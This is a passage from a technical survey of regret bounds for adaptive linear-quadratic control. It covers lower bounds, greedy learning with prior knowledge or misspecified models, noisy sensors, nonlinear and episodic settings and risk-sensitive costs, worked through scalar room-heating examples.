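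Liu extended the result to systems in which the unknown parameters enter both A and B. To follow the reasoning in the unit example, let b = 1 + s and a = 1 + 0.618s, with s no larger than T^(−1/4). All these candidate systems have the same closed loop under the gain −0.618. The learner knows that the system lies on this line but doesn't know s.

The information about s is the expected sum of (u + 0.618x)². If s is the true value, the best gain is about −0.618 − 0.236s. The deviation therefore splits into two parts:

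u + 0.618x = (u − K_s x) − 0.236 s x,

where K_s is the best gain for s. The squares of the first part add up to about R/2.618, where R is the regret. The second part is present even if the learner plays optimally, since the optimal gain for s differs slightly from −0.618. Because s² is at most 1/√T, its squares add up to at most a constant times √T. Together, with the inequality (c + d)² ≤ 2c² + 2d², the information is at most about

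0.76 R + 0.13 √T.

For general systems, Liu proves that the information collected about an invisible direction in the first half of the run is at most a constant times R + √T + 1.

Limited information makes the gain inaccurate. The Cramér–Rao inequality, which bounds the error of an estimate from below by the inverse of the information, applies only to unbiased estimates, and a learner has no reason to use one. Both papers instead use van Trees' inequality, which covers every estimate but averages the error over a prior distribution of s. The average squared error is at least the inverse of the sum of the information in the data and in the prior. A prior concentrated on an interval of width T^(−1/4) contributes information of order √T.

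The learner doesn't have to state an estimate of the gain, because its inputs already contain one. Liu fits the inputs to the states over the steps from T/4 to T/2 and treats the fitted gain as the estimate. If it is off by a squared error of order 1/(R + √T), the inputs over those steps have deviated from the optimum by a total of order T/(R + √T). The regret is at least of the same order, so

R + C ≥ cT / (R + √T + C),

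with positive constants c and C.

To solve this inequality for large T, drop C and write R = ρ√T. The condition becomes ρ(ρ + 1) ≥ c, so

ρ ≥ (√(1 + 4c) − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is positive for every c > 0, so R grows at least like √T. The table shows the inequality for a million steps with c = 1 and C = 0.

| Supposed regret R | R + √T | Regret that the inequality requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (log T) | 1,014 | 986 |
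| 100 | 1,100 | 909 |
| 618 | 1,618 | 618 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

A regret of 14 or 100 is impossible because a learner that deviates so little from the optimum collects too little information to stay near it. The smallest regret consistent with this tradeoff is 618.

The minimum regret is much lower with the unit example's own constants. A rough version of the calculation, with s in an interval about three times as wide, gives around 0.07√T, or 70 after a million steps. The tuned exploration noise of the previous section adds about 1,890 to the regret over the same number of steps, counting the errors in b, so better methods could still reduce the regret by a large constant factor.

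Liu's bound applies to every policy whose inputs depend only on past data and on random numbers independent of the system. The policy can use the horizon, the noise distribution, the nominal system and the size of the interval containing the unknown parameter. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its density must be smooth enough for the Fisher information to be finite. Liu's bound holds for all sufficiently long horizons, whereas Ziemann and Sandberg's theorem guarantees √T regret only along some sequence of growing horizons.

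The argument requires a direction in parameter space that affects the gain but that process noise alone does not reveal. Without such a direction, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only log T.

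## Prior knowledge that lets greedy control learn, 2018 to 2026

The square-root lower bounds depend on a change of (A, B) that alters the optimal gain but leaves the closed loop unchanged. An engineer often knows enough about a plant to rule out such changes. For example, the heater's strength may be on its label while the room's insulation is uncertain, or the insulation may be known and the heater's strength unknown. Either way, only one number is unknown, and the process noise can supply the data to estimate it.

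### One unknown coefficient

If the learner knows b, it can estimate a by regressing x(t+1) − b u(t), which equals a x(t) + w(t), on x(t). The variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the sum of x(t)², and process noise makes that sum grow in proportion to time under any gain. In the unit example, the standard error of a is about 0.009 after 10,000 steps. The optimal gain changes by −0.829 per unit of a, so the loss at step t is about 2.618 × 0.829²/t, or 1.8/t. This adds up to 1.8 log T, or about 17 after 10,000 steps. Knowing b avoids the further 189 that exploration noise and errors in b added when both coefficients were unknown.

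If the learner knows a instead, it regresses x(t+1) − a x(t) on u(t). Under feedback, u(t) = kx(t), so process noise provides information about b only through the gain k. In the unit example, each step provides 0.447 units of information, and the estimate of b has a standard error of 0.015 after 10,000 steps. The optimal gain changes by 0.276 per unit of b, and the loss is about 0.52/t.

The same calculation works for any knowledge that confines the system to a line through the true one. Let (Δa, Δb) be the direction of the line and g the rate at which the optimal gain changes along it. With σ = 1, the regret of greedy control is then roughly

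(r + b²p) × g² / (Δa + kΔb)² × log T.

The table applies this formula to the unit example, leaving out the startup cost. The last row shows the tuned exploration noise from before.

| What the learner knows | Direction left open | Regret after 10,000 steps | Regret after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (1, 0) | 17 | 25 |
| a | (0, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| the ratio a/b | (1, 1) | 50 | 76 |
| the value of a − 0.7b | (0.7, 1) | 332 | 498 |
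| nothing | any | 206 | 1,915 |

The direction (0.7, 1) is close to the invisible direction (0.618, 1), so the learner gains little information about where the true parameters lie on the line. Its regret is still logarithmic, but over 10,000 steps it does worse than a learner with no prior knowledge that adds noise.

With several states and inputs, knowing B still rules out every invisible change, as in the scalar problem. Knowing A leaves the condition ΔB K = 0, which rules out every change of B only if K has full row rank, meaning that the optimal inputs vary in all m directions. K cannot have full row rank when there are more inputs than states. Suppose a room with a = 1 has two heaters, each with b = 1 and r = 1. Using both gives an average cost of 1.366. A learner who knows a but starts with an estimate of b = 0 for the second heater uses only the first, at an average cost of 1.618.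 Because the second heater never runs, the learner never gets data that would correct the estimate and loses 0.252 per step indefinitely.

### A short initial phase and a fallback

In *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, Cassel, Cohen and Koren proved finite-time bounds of order log² T on expected regret when the learner knows B, and when it knows A and the optimal gain has full row rank. In both cases the learner must also know the cost matrices, upper bounds on the norms of A and B and on the optimal cost, and a stabilising gain K₀. The bounds assume positive definite cost matrices and Gaussian noise that affects every state variable equally.

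The algorithm for known B adds no noise at all:

1. It plays K₀ for an initial phase with a length of order log T.
2. It estimates A by regularised least squares and computes the greedy gain.
3. It plays this gain until the run is four times as long as before, then estimates again.
4. If the state or the gain ever exceeds a preset bound, it returns to K₀ for the rest of the run.

Each phase is four times as long as the one before, and the squared error in A is a quarter as large. Each phase therefore adds about the same amount to the regret, in proportion to the length of the initial phase. That length and the number of phases are both of order log T, so the total regret is of order log² T.

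The fallback is necessary because the bound is on expected regret. An unlucky estimate can produce an unstable gain, and a closed-loop coefficient of 1.1 multiplies the state by about 10⁴¹ in a thousand steps. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, this would dominate the average. With the fallback, such failures add only a bounded amount to the expected regret.

The prescribed constants are too conservative to use. In the unit example, with a horizon of a million steps, the formula requires an initial phase of at least nine million steps.

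If the learner knows A instead, the initial phase must make the estimate of B accurate enough for a safe gain and establish that this gain is far enough from losing rank. The algorithm therefore adds noise of variance σ² to K₀x. After each phase it checks whether the smallest eigenvalue of K̂K̂', where K̂ is the estimated gain, exceeds a threshold, and it halves the threshold if it doesn't. The learner thus doesn't need to know μ, the smallest eigenvalue of KK' at the optimal gain. Because the algorithm quadruples the data whenever it halves the threshold, exploration lasts for a time proportional to 1/μ², and the regret bound contains the same factor. Afterwards K̂ stays far enough from losing rank for process noise to excite every input direction, and the algorithm stops adding noise.

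The dependence on μ is not just a weakness of the proof. The lower bound that Cassel and colleagues proved for one state and one input sets a = 1/√5 and makes b either ½T^(−1/4) or its negative, with unit cost weights. For a million steps, b is ±0.016 and the best gain is about ∓0.009. Averaged over the two signs, the expected regret of any algorithm is at least

σ²√T/3,100 − 4σ²

for horizons of 12,000 steps or more, though the bound is positive only above about 1.5 × 10⁸ steps. The formula for a line gives the same picture. With a known, its coefficient approaches 1/b² as b shrinks, which is 4√T here, so the logarithmic rate is no help. Vignola and colleagues observe that their related lower bound still holds after they remove the one system with an optimal gain of exactly zero. A logarithmic guarantee for a whole family of systems with known A therefore needs a positive lower limit on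 μ, not just a nonzero gain in each system.

### Exploration that stops and exploration that goes on

The algorithm for known A and the methods for fully unknown systems both add noise, but for different purposes. In the unit example, adding noise of variance one for 25 steps raises the control cost by about 65 and reduces the standard error of the estimate of b to 0.2.

If the learner knows a, it can stop exploring at this point. Each further step under feedback adds 0.447 units of information about b, so after 1,000 steps the standard error is below 0.05 and still shrinking. If the learner does not know a, further steps add almost nothing, because the feedback hides the remaining error. An error of 0.2 then adds 0.0068 to the loss at each step, which comes to 68 after 10,000 steps and 6,800 after a million. A longer exploration phase reduces this loss, but even the best length gives a total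 of about 1.34√T.

In the known-A case, the initial phase must be slightly longer for longer horizons, because the probability of failure must be small compared with 1/T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and √T by 10.

Jedra and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that even the second logarithm is avoidable. With n states and m inputs, their expected regret is of order

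- n² log T if the learner knows B,
- n(n + m) log T if it knows A and the optimal gain has full row rank.

The first rate matches a lower bound that Lai proved in 1986, and the authors conjecture that the second is optimal too. For the pole on a cart, the two factors are 16 and 20. The previous bounds had an unspecified polynomial in n and m, whose degree Jedra and Proutiere estimate to be at least eight.

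The improvement comes from the treatment of failures. Cassel and colleagues fix one failure probability, T⁻², before the run begins, which increases the regret bound in every phase. Jedra and Proutiere instead bound the regret for every failure probability δ at once. Their bound grows only like log(1/δ), so averaging over δ increases it by only a constant factor. Their algorithm doesn't require the horizon or any bounds on A and B, although it still needs a stabilising gain. It may update its estimate at every step, and it replaces the permanent fallback with a temporary one. When the sum of squared states grows too large, it switches to K₀, then returns to the greedy gain once the sum has fallen below a lower limit. The expected number of steps under K₀ is finite.

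For known A, the algorithm also adds noise on top of K₀, but only while the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of uu' is below √t. In the unit example, the optimal inputs alone raise this eigenvalue above √t after about five steps. In the lower-bound example, where the gain is 0.009, they would need about 10⁸ steps. Until then, noise has to keep the eigenvalue near √t, which means adding noise at about √t of the first t steps. The algorithm therefore explores at the square-root rate in the case where the lower bound makes that rate unavoidable.

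### Known zeros, low rank and other structure

Prior knowledge rarely comes as a complete matrix. An engineer may know which variables influence each other but not how strongly. In *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, Faradonbeh and colleagues gave a condition for such cases. Let Γ be the set of models that the learner considers possible. The condition requires a constant β such that, for every stabilisable model (A, B) in Γ and the gain K₁ of any such model,

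‖K(A, B) − K(A₀, B₀)‖ ≤ β ‖(A − A₀) + (B − B₀)K₁‖,

where (A₀, B₀) is the true system. In other words, a possible model that predicts the closed loop nearly correctly must also have nearly the right optimal gain. Greedy control with least squares restricted to Γ then has regret of order log² T. The result is asymptotic, and it allows small errors in the estimate as long as they shrink like 1/√T.

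Counting dimensions gives the minimum knowledge needed. The system has n(n + m) unknown entries, and Γ can have at most n(n + m) − m·rank(A₀) dimensions. For the pole on a cart with an invertible A₀, there are 20 entries and Γ can have at most 16 dimensions, so the engineer must know at least four entries or four relations between entries. Knowing that at least four entries are zero can be enough, even without knowing which, because only finitely many patterns are possible. A bound on the rank of (A, B) can also be enough, but not if A₀ is invertible, because the rank is then already the highest possible.

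The count is necessary but not sufficient, because the direction in which the remaining parameters can vary also matters. The family a = 1 + 0.618s, b = 1 + s, from the lower bound for unknown A and B, has one free parameter, as the count allows for a scalar system. But it varies along the invisible direction, and its regret grows like √T.

### A set of models that is slightly wrong

Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose the heater is labeled b = 1.1 but the true value is 1. Regressing x(t+1) − 1.1u(t) on x(t) then gives about 1.064 for a. At the gain chosen for these values, −0.640, they predict the same average next state as the true system, so the data don't correct the error. The loss is 0.0015 per step, or 15 over 10,000 steps and 1,500 over a million. A learner who ignores the label and adds noise has a higher total loss for about the first 1.6 million steps and a lower one afterwards.

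Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, studied this trade-off in general. Their learner models (A, B) as a combination of given basis matrices with unknown weights. The basis might have come from data on similar systems, so it is slightly wrong. Let d be the distance between the space spanned by the learner's basis and the correct space.

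The regret depends on an excitation condition. Every unit-length combination (ΔA, ΔB) of the basis matrices has to change A + BK by at least some α > 0, both at the initial gain and at the optimal one. If this holds, greedy control without added noise has an expected regret of at most

c₁ log² T + c₂ d² T.

If it fails, the learner has to add noise, and the bound becomes

c₀ log² T + c₁√T log T + c₂ √d T.

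When d = 0, the first bound covers known B, and known A with a gain of full row rank. If d = 0.01 and all constants are one, the linear term in the first bound stays below √T for 10⁸ steps. The linear term in the second bound exceeds √T after 100 steps, partly because the algorithm keeps the variance of the exploration noise at or above a multiple of √d. A slightly wrong basis therefore does much less harm when the feedback itself excites all its directions.

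Lee and colleagues simulated a linearised pole on a cart. A model with five unknown parameters satisfied the condition, and greedy control without noise had logarithmic regret. When they added a sixth basis matrix that violated the condition, they had to add noise, and regret grew like √T, though more slowly than with all 20 entries unknown. When they perturbed the five-parameter basis by distances of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, regret began far below that of the learner without prior knowledge but ended above it each time. The same happened with a basis fitted to data from five other carts, at a distance of 0.204 from the correct one. With the sixth matrix and added noise, a distance of 0.05 was enough to lose the advantage quickly. These simulations fall outside the theorems, which require much smaller distances and much longer initial phases.

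A learner who never revises the basis cannot avoid the linear term. Lee and colleagues suggest that the learner could also estimate A and B from scratch, and switch to that estimate once its confidence set becomes smaller than the possible error in the basis. They leave this for later work.

### Systems with noisy sensors

In many plants the controller receives only a noisy output, y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t), instead of the state. *Logarithmic Regret Bound in Partially Observable Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for this case, AdaptOn, whose regret grows like a power of log T. The algorithm assumes the plant is stable without control.

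AdaptOn starts with a fixed period of random Gaussian inputs, then works in epochs of doubling length. At the start of each epoch, it regresses the output on recent outputs and inputs. The errors in this regression are the prediction errors of the Kalman filter, the optimal state estimator. Because these errors are independent over time, least squares also works under feedback. Within an epoch, AdaptOn subtracts the estimated effect of its own inputs from the outputs to recover what the plant would have done without control. It uses this to calculate the control cost of any other controller under the same disturbances, and improves its own controller by gradient steps. Earlier methods estimated the model once, from the random inputs, and had regret of order √T. AdaptOn re-estimates the model in every epoch, so the squared model error keeps falling like 1/t.

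The comparison is weaker than in the results above, however, because regret here is the excess over the best controller in a given set. The analysis also assumes that every controller in that set excites the plant persistently. The result extends to the truly optimal controller only if the set contains a close approximation to it. This condition is demanding because the optimal controller runs a Kalman filter with n internal states, so its inputs obey a fixed linear recursion in the last n inputs and the corresponding outputs. A regression on more than n past steps then has linearly dependent regressors. A close approximation breaks this dependence only slightly, so the constants in the bound can be very large.

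Lale and colleagues argued that Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound doesn't apply to plants with sensor noise, because that noise never stops. But in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022), Ziemann and Sandberg showed that √T regret can be unavoidable for these plants too, when the optimal policy is uninformative.

Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, considers a bounded family of plants, specified by the designer, whose matrices depend linearly on the unknown parameters. The worst-case expected regret over the family either stays bounded or grows like log T, a power of T, or T itself. It stays bounded if all plants in the family have the same optimal controller. Otherwise the rate depends on how fast the information that separates two plants vanishes as their optimal controllers approach each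 other. If ρ ≥ 1 is the smallest exponent for which this information is at least a constant times the ρ-th power of the squared difference between the controllers, the regret is of order log T for ρ = 1 and T^(1−1/ρ) for ρ > 1. The value ρ = 2 gives the familiar √T, and Liu gives a family with ρ = 3/2 and regret of order T^(1/3). A finite calculation determines the rate before any data arrive.

Regret can grow linearly when part of the cost depends on a state the learner can't observe. In Liu's example, a sensor gives a reading y(t) of a state z(t) that is fresh noise at every step. A second state follows h(t+1) = θz(t) + u(t) + w(t) and enters the cost, but it has no sensor, and the learner doesn't see the realised cost either. The best input is −θy(t)/4. Nothing the learner observes depends on θ, so exploration can't help. If the cost depends only on the measured output and the input, regret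 never grows faster than √T.

### Nonlinear systems

*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), φ) + w(t). The learner knows the smooth function f but not the parameter vector φ. It controls the system for N episodes of H steps and may choose a new policy for each episode.

The central assumption is that the data that the optimal policy generates has positive definite Fisher information about φ, so that each parameter influences the states the policy visits. For linear systems, this holds if the learner knows B, or if it knows A and the optimal gain has full row rank. It fails in general if A and B are both unknown. Lale and colleagues assume that every available policy is informative, but the assumption here covers only the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't need to know in advance.

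Their algorithm has two phases. It first plays an exploration policy for a number of episodes that grows like a power of log N, and fits φ by nonlinear least squares. This confines φ to a small ball in which the optimal policy for any candidate φ generates informative data. The algorithm then plays the greedy policy in each episode and takes one gradient step on the squared prediction error. Because the data are informative, the squared prediction error is strongly convex within the ball. The squared error in φ after i episodes is then of order 1/i, as in the linear case, and so is the excess cost. The total regret grows like a power of log N. If the optimal policy isn't informative, another algorithm in the same paper has regret of order √N.

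The first test system has a two-dimensional state that a force pushes away from an unknown point. The input acts on the state in a known way, so this resembles the case of known B. Over 3,000 episodes of ten steps each, including 100 exploration episodes, the regret grew like a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second test system was a pole on a cart, with nonlinear dynamics, five unknown parameters and a neural network as the controller. The cost soon approached that of a controller trained on the true parameters, but the regret didn't follow a clean logarithmic curve. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy cost measurements and imperfect training of the network.

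The bound grows at least in proportion to the episode length H because the proof allows errors to build up within an episode, so longer episodes don't improve the guarantee. In a short run, the best gain changes from step to step, which provides information that the theorem doesn't use.

### Greedy value iteration

Saravanan and Salla (2026), in *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?*, study when reinforcement learning with finitely many actions can succeed without exploration. Their learner estimates the value of each action as a linear function of known features. After each episode it fits these functions by regularised least squares, working backwards from the last step, and then always takes the action with the highest estimate.

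They call the obstacle a decoy, meaning another environment that the learner's assumptions allow. The current policy generates exactly the same data in the decoy as in the real environment, but it is optimal only in the decoy. The false models in Polderman's theory play the same role in linear control. For Polderman's gambler, who has abandoned the better slot machine, the decoy is a world where that machine never pays. Saravanan and Salla prove that greedy learning can lose at least N/2 over N episodes in an example with two steps, two actions and two features.

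If a decoy exists, some direction in feature space changes the comparison between actions in states the policy visits, but the policy's own data never excite that direction. The converse holds if the class of possible environments is rich enough to contain the decoy. When no suboptimal greedy policy has a decoy, regret grows at most like √N, up to logarithmic factors and under some boundedness conditions. If every suboptimal policy also misses a clearly better action with at least some fixed probability, regret grows only like a power of log N.

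This last condition has no counterpart in linear control, where a gain can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount. The logarithmic rate in linear control comes from the quadratic loss, under which small errors add little loss. In both settings, the data needn't identify everything. Earlier guarantees for greedy value iteration required the policy's data to excite all feature directions, but Saravanan and Salla give an example where it succeeds without this, as minimum variance control does.

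## Short repeated runs that excite themselves, 2020 to 2025

Many control tasks restart, as an exothermic batch reactor does with each new batch. In one endless run with unknown A and B, the gain K settles at a single value. The data then determine only A + BK, so the learner generally has to add exploration noise, which worsens control. If the task ends after H steps and starts again, the optimal gain depends on how many steps remain, so every episode gives the learner data on a different combination of A and B for each of these gains.

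### Three steps and three gains

If the room has a = b = q = r = 1 and each episode lasts three steps, with no cost on the temperature after the third, we can compute the optimal gains by working backwards from the last step.

- At the last step, heating can't lower any cost that still counts, so the best input is zero. The remaining cost is x², so p = 1.
- One step earlier, the input minimises u² + (x + u)². The gain is −0.5, and p rises to 1.5.
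- At the first step, the input minimises u² + 1.5(x + u)². The gain is −0.6.

With more steps the gains would continue as −8/13, −21/34 and so on toward −0.618, the gain of the endless problem.

| Step | Gain | Slope of next state against state, a + bk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Any two rows determine the system. The last row gives a = 1 directly, and the second row then gives b = (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. The first two rows also work, since subtracting one from the other leaves 0.1b = 0.1, but dividing by 0.1 magnifies errors in the slopes far more than dividing by 0.5. Most of the information about b comes from the difference between the last step and the others.

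This contrast rules out the false models of the endless problem. In an endless run, a learner could keep the false estimates a = 0.770 and b = 0.5 forever. In the three-step task, those estimates lead it to play the gains −0.414, −0.308 and 0. At the last step its model predicts a slope of 0.770, but the true slope is 1. The gap exceeds two standard errors after about 46 episodes when σ = 1.

Suppose each episode starts at x = 1 and the noise variance is one. After N episodes under the optimal gains, the standard errors are about 0.87/√N for a and 2.0/√N for b. Both shrink at the fast 1/√N rate without exploration noise. The greedy learner's expected loss in the next episode is about 0.90/N, so its total loss over N episodes grows as about 0.90 ln N, or about 8 after 10,000 episodes.

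The learner gets this information without deliberate exploration because the optimal controller also stops heating before the end. This depends on the cost of the final state. If the state after the third step costs 1.618x², its value when the room keeps running, all three optimal gains are −0.618 and b again can't be identified from the data. With a terminal cost of x², the same as in an ordinary step, the gains are −0.615, −0.6 and −0.5. They still differ, but one episode then provides only about 1/28 as much information about b. Dividing a continuing process into episodes therefore helps only if the ending changes the optimal control.

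### What a restart is worth

A longer episode has more steps, but most of them use nearly the same gain, so the information about b, after allowing for the uncertainty about a, levels off at about 0.51 units per episode. The table shows a million steps divided into episodes of different lengths, again with no terminal cost.

| Episode length H | Episodes | Information about b per episode | Standard error of b after a million steps |
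|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333,333 | 0.25 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.43 | 0.0048 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.044 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.4 |

In the endless problem, the tuned exploration noise supplies about 360 units of information about b over a million steps, and the total regret is about 1,900. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps supply about 510 units without exploration noise. However, an error in b then adds to the loss at each of the 1,000 steps, and the regret is roughly 0.33 H ln N, or 2,300. With 10,000 episodes of H = 100 steps, the same formula gives about 310. Restarts therefore clearly help when episodes are much shorter than the square root of the total number of steps. With longer episodes, a learner in this example would do about as well using exploration noise instead of restarts.

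### Greedy control in continuous time

The first regret bound of this kind concerned systems that run in continuous time. Basei, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic regret for episodic continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning*, studied the equation

dx = (Ax + Bu) dt + dw,

where w is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of independent noise. Each episode lasts for a time H and starts from the same state. The cost is the integral of x'Qx + u'Ru, with Q and R positive definite and no terminal cost. The optimal gain is

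K(t) = −R⁻¹B'P(t),

where P solves the differential equation

−dP/dt = A'P + PA − PBR⁻¹B'P + Q, with P(H) = 0.

When all the coefficients of a scalar system are one, the gain is about −1.69 with one unit of time left, −0.76 with half a unit left and 0 at the end.

The main structural result is that data collected under the optimal control identify A and B if and only if B has full column rank, meaning that no nonzero combination of inputs has zero effect on the state. Identifying them from an endless run requires further conditions. The proof determines when the expected information matrix of one episode can be singular.

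Suppose it fails. Then some nonzero vector v, with a state part v₁ and an input part v₂, satisfies v₁ + K(t)'v₂ = 0 at every time t. This equation must hold because the noise reaches all state variables, so the state varies in every direction after the start. At the end of the episode K is zero, so v₁ = 0 and therefore P(t)BR⁻¹v₂ = 0 for all t. If P(t)y = 0 throughout some interval, multiplying the equation for P by y on both sides gives y'Qy = 0, and since Q is positive definite, y = 0. So BR⁻¹v₂ = 0. If B has full column rank, v₂ is zero too, contradicting v ≠ 0. Conversely, if some nonzero combination of inputs cancels out, the optimal controller never uses it, and the data contain no information about its effect.

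Full column rank is impossible when there are more inputs than states. In the earlier two-heater room, restarts don't help the learner that starts with an estimate of zero for the second heater, because it never uses that heater. In the three-step version, the optimal cost with both heaters is 3.70 per episode, but this learner's cost stays at 4.10.

For systems that do satisfy the condition, Basei and colleagues prove a regret bound for greedy least squares without exploration noise. The learner starts from a guess of A and B whose B part must also have full column rank. It plays the corresponding gains for a batch of m₀ episodes, estimates A and B from that batch by regularised least squares, and then plays the new gains for a batch twice as long. Each estimate uses only the latest batch. With probability at least 1 − π²δ/3, the regret after N episodes is at most a constant times

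ln N × ln ln N + ln(1/δ) × ln N,

for all N at once. The first batch has to be long enough, with a length proportional to ln(1/δ). For δ = 0.01, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 97 per cent.

The bound rests on the same quadratic loss as in the endless problem. For any control u, the excess cost over the optimum equals the expected integral of

(x − x*)'Q(x − x*) + (u − u*)'R(u − u*),

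where x* and u* are the optimal state and input under the same noise. The first-order terms vanish because u* is optimal, so an error of size ε in the estimates again raises the cost by order ε².

Estimation is simpler than in a single run because the episodes in a batch are independent once the learner has fixed its gains. Averages over m episodes therefore concentrate around their means, and the squared estimation error is of order ln(1/δ)/m. As in the algorithm of Cassel and colleagues, each of the roughly log₂ N batches adds about the same amount to the regret.

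The extra factor ln ln N, about 2.6 for a million episodes, arises because the error bound must hold in all batches at once. The proof allows batch l a failure probability proportional to 1/l², which adds a term of order ln l to the loss in that batch. The rough calculation for the three-step room gives ln N without the extra factor, so the factor probably comes from the method of proof. Discarding old batches also raises the constant multiplying ln N. In the room example, the loss is about 1.8 per batch, or 2.6 ln N in total, compared with 0.90 ln N for a learner that updates after every episode and keeps all its data.

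### Acting and observing at separate moments

A digital controller can't change its input continuously or record a whole trajectory. The same paper therefore analyses a learner that divides each episode into steps of length τ, holds the input constant during each step, and observes the state only at the grid points. It computes its gains from a discrete-time Riccati recursion for the approximate system

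x(t + τ) = x(t) + τ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)) + noise.

The time step causes two errors. First, a piecewise constant input isn't optimal for the continuous system even when the learner knows A and B, and the loss per episode from this is of order τ². Second, the approximate system is slightly wrong, so the least-squares estimate has a bias of order τ however many episodes it uses. Because the loss is quadratic, the bias also adds a loss of order τ². The total regret is the earlier bound plus a term of order

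sum over batches l of 2ˡ τ(l)²,

where τ(l) is the time step in batch l. For a fixed δ, Basei and colleagues require only that τ stays below some limit.

With a fixed time step, the extra term grows like τ²N. If τ = 0.01 and all constants are one, it reaches 100 after a million episodes, compared with 36 for ln N × ln ln N. If the learner refines the grid by a factor of √2 with each batch, every batch contributes the same amount to the sum, and the total is again of order ln N. Over ten doublings, the number of episodes per batch rises by a factor of 1,024 and the grid becomes 32 times as fine. The regularisation weight also has to shrink with τ, or the regularisation term would come to dominate the data as the grid becomes finer.

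Part of the linear term arises because regret is measured against the best continuous-time controller, which no controller with a fixed sampling period can match. An engineer who can't sample faster would rather compare the learner with the best sampled controller, and a discrete-time analysis is more informative for that comparison.

### A cost that penalises risk

In discrete time, Xu, Gao and He (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator*, extended the approach to controllers that penalize variability in cost. One application they describe is a bank that must sell a large block of shares within a day. Its trades move the price, which leads to linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and the bank may prefer a predictable cost to a slightly lower average. The task restarts each day with a new block to sell.

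If S is the total cost of an episode, the controller minimises

J = (1/γ) log E exp(γS/2).

For small γ, this is approximately half the mean of S plus γ/8 times its variance. A positive γ makes the controller risk-averse, and the limit γ → 0 gives the ordinary problem. If γ is too large, J is infinite for every controller.

When A and B are known, a formula that Jacobson published in 1973 gives the optimal gains. With noise of variance one in each state variable, it replaces P in the usual expression for the gain with

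P̃ = (I − γP)⁻¹P,

which is larger than P. In the three-step room with γ = 0.1, the gains become −0.643, −0.526 and 0 instead of −0.6, −0.5 and 0. The controller heats and cools harder because large deviations now matter more. In ordinary LQR the size of the noise doesn't affect the gain, but here it does.

The identifiability condition of Xu and colleagues concerns the whole sequence of optimal gains. It requires that the only vector v = (v₁, v₂) with

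v₁ + K(t)'v₂ = 0 for every step t

is zero. In terms of the invisible directions of the endless problem, a change of the system must satisfy ΔA + ΔB K(t) = 0 at all H steps to stay invisible, and the condition excludes every nonzero change of this kind. With one input, two different gains are enough. With m inputs, the differences between the gains have to vary in all m input directions.

The paper proves that this is equivalent to a positive definite expected information matrix under the optimal control. The proof relies on noise making the state vary in every direction, but the state is fixed at the first step of an episode. For a two-step room that starts at x = 0, the gains −0.5 and 0 satisfy the condition, but every input is zero, so the learner can't learn b. This gap does no harm in the example because the optimal inputs are also zero.

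The condition holds if A is invertible, B has full column rank, Q is positive definite and there is no terminal cost. The last gain is then zero, so least squares can estimate A from the last step. The gain before it has full row rank, so once A is known, least squares can estimate B from that step. This is the known-A case of Cassel and colleagues, except that A is estimated from each episode's data instead of being given. If an episode has three or more steps, noise has entered the state before both of these steps, so the fixed starting state is no longer a problem.

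The continuous-time theorem holds even when A isn't invertible. In discrete time, if a scalar system has a = 0, its next state doesn't depend on its current one, so the optimal input is always zero and b can't be estimated from the data.

### Greedy learning with and without the condition

Xu and colleagues' first algorithm is greedy least squares with batches that double in length, as in the continuous-time work. Under the condition, its regret after N episodes is of order log N × log log N with high probability. The algorithm takes N as an input. If N is unknown, restarting the algorithm after 4, 16, 256, 65,536 episodes and so on, squaring the number each time, keeps the regret bound at the same order.

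1. Within a batch, the episodes are independent, so the error ε in the estimates of A and B is of order one over the square root of the batch length, up to logarithms.

2. The error in the estimates makes the Riccati solution wrong. The proof bounds this one step at a time, from the end of the episode to its beginning, and shows that the error in each gain is of order ε.

3. The expected losses of the individual steps can't simply be added up, because J is the logarithm of an expected exponential. However, the square-completion identity still works inside the exponential. With ΔK(t) for the gain error, the excess of J over its optimum is

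(1/γ) log E exp( (γ/2) × sum over t of x'ΔK(t)'(R + B'P̃B)ΔK(t)x ),

where P̃ belongs to the following step. Jacobson's formula for Gaussian states turns this into a sum of log-determinants, each of order ε².

4. A batch therefore adds its length times ε², which is a constant up to a term of order log l for batch number l. Summing over the batches gives log N × log log N.

The second algorithm doesn't need the condition. After every episode it updates its estimates from all the data so far, and in episode k it adds independent Gaussian noise of variance k^(−1/2) to each input. This is the same square-root trade-off as in the infinite-horizon problem, but counted in episodes instead of steps. It gives regret of order √N over N episodes, up to logarithms.

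In the room example, with a terminal cost of 1.618x² and γ near zero, all three gains are equal and the condition fails. Noise of variance k^(−1/2) then adds about 1,570 to the expected total cost over 10,000 episodes. Even at the best noise scale, the noise and estimation errors together add about 330. Without the terminal cost, the condition holds and the greedy learner's errors add about 8.

### Why the greedy method lost in the simulations

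Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms on three systems: one from earlier work by Dean and colleagues, a random system with seven states and four inputs, and a flying robot. They averaged 150 runs per system and reported similar results for all three. The initial guesses of A and B were random, and the first greedy batch had 500 episodes.

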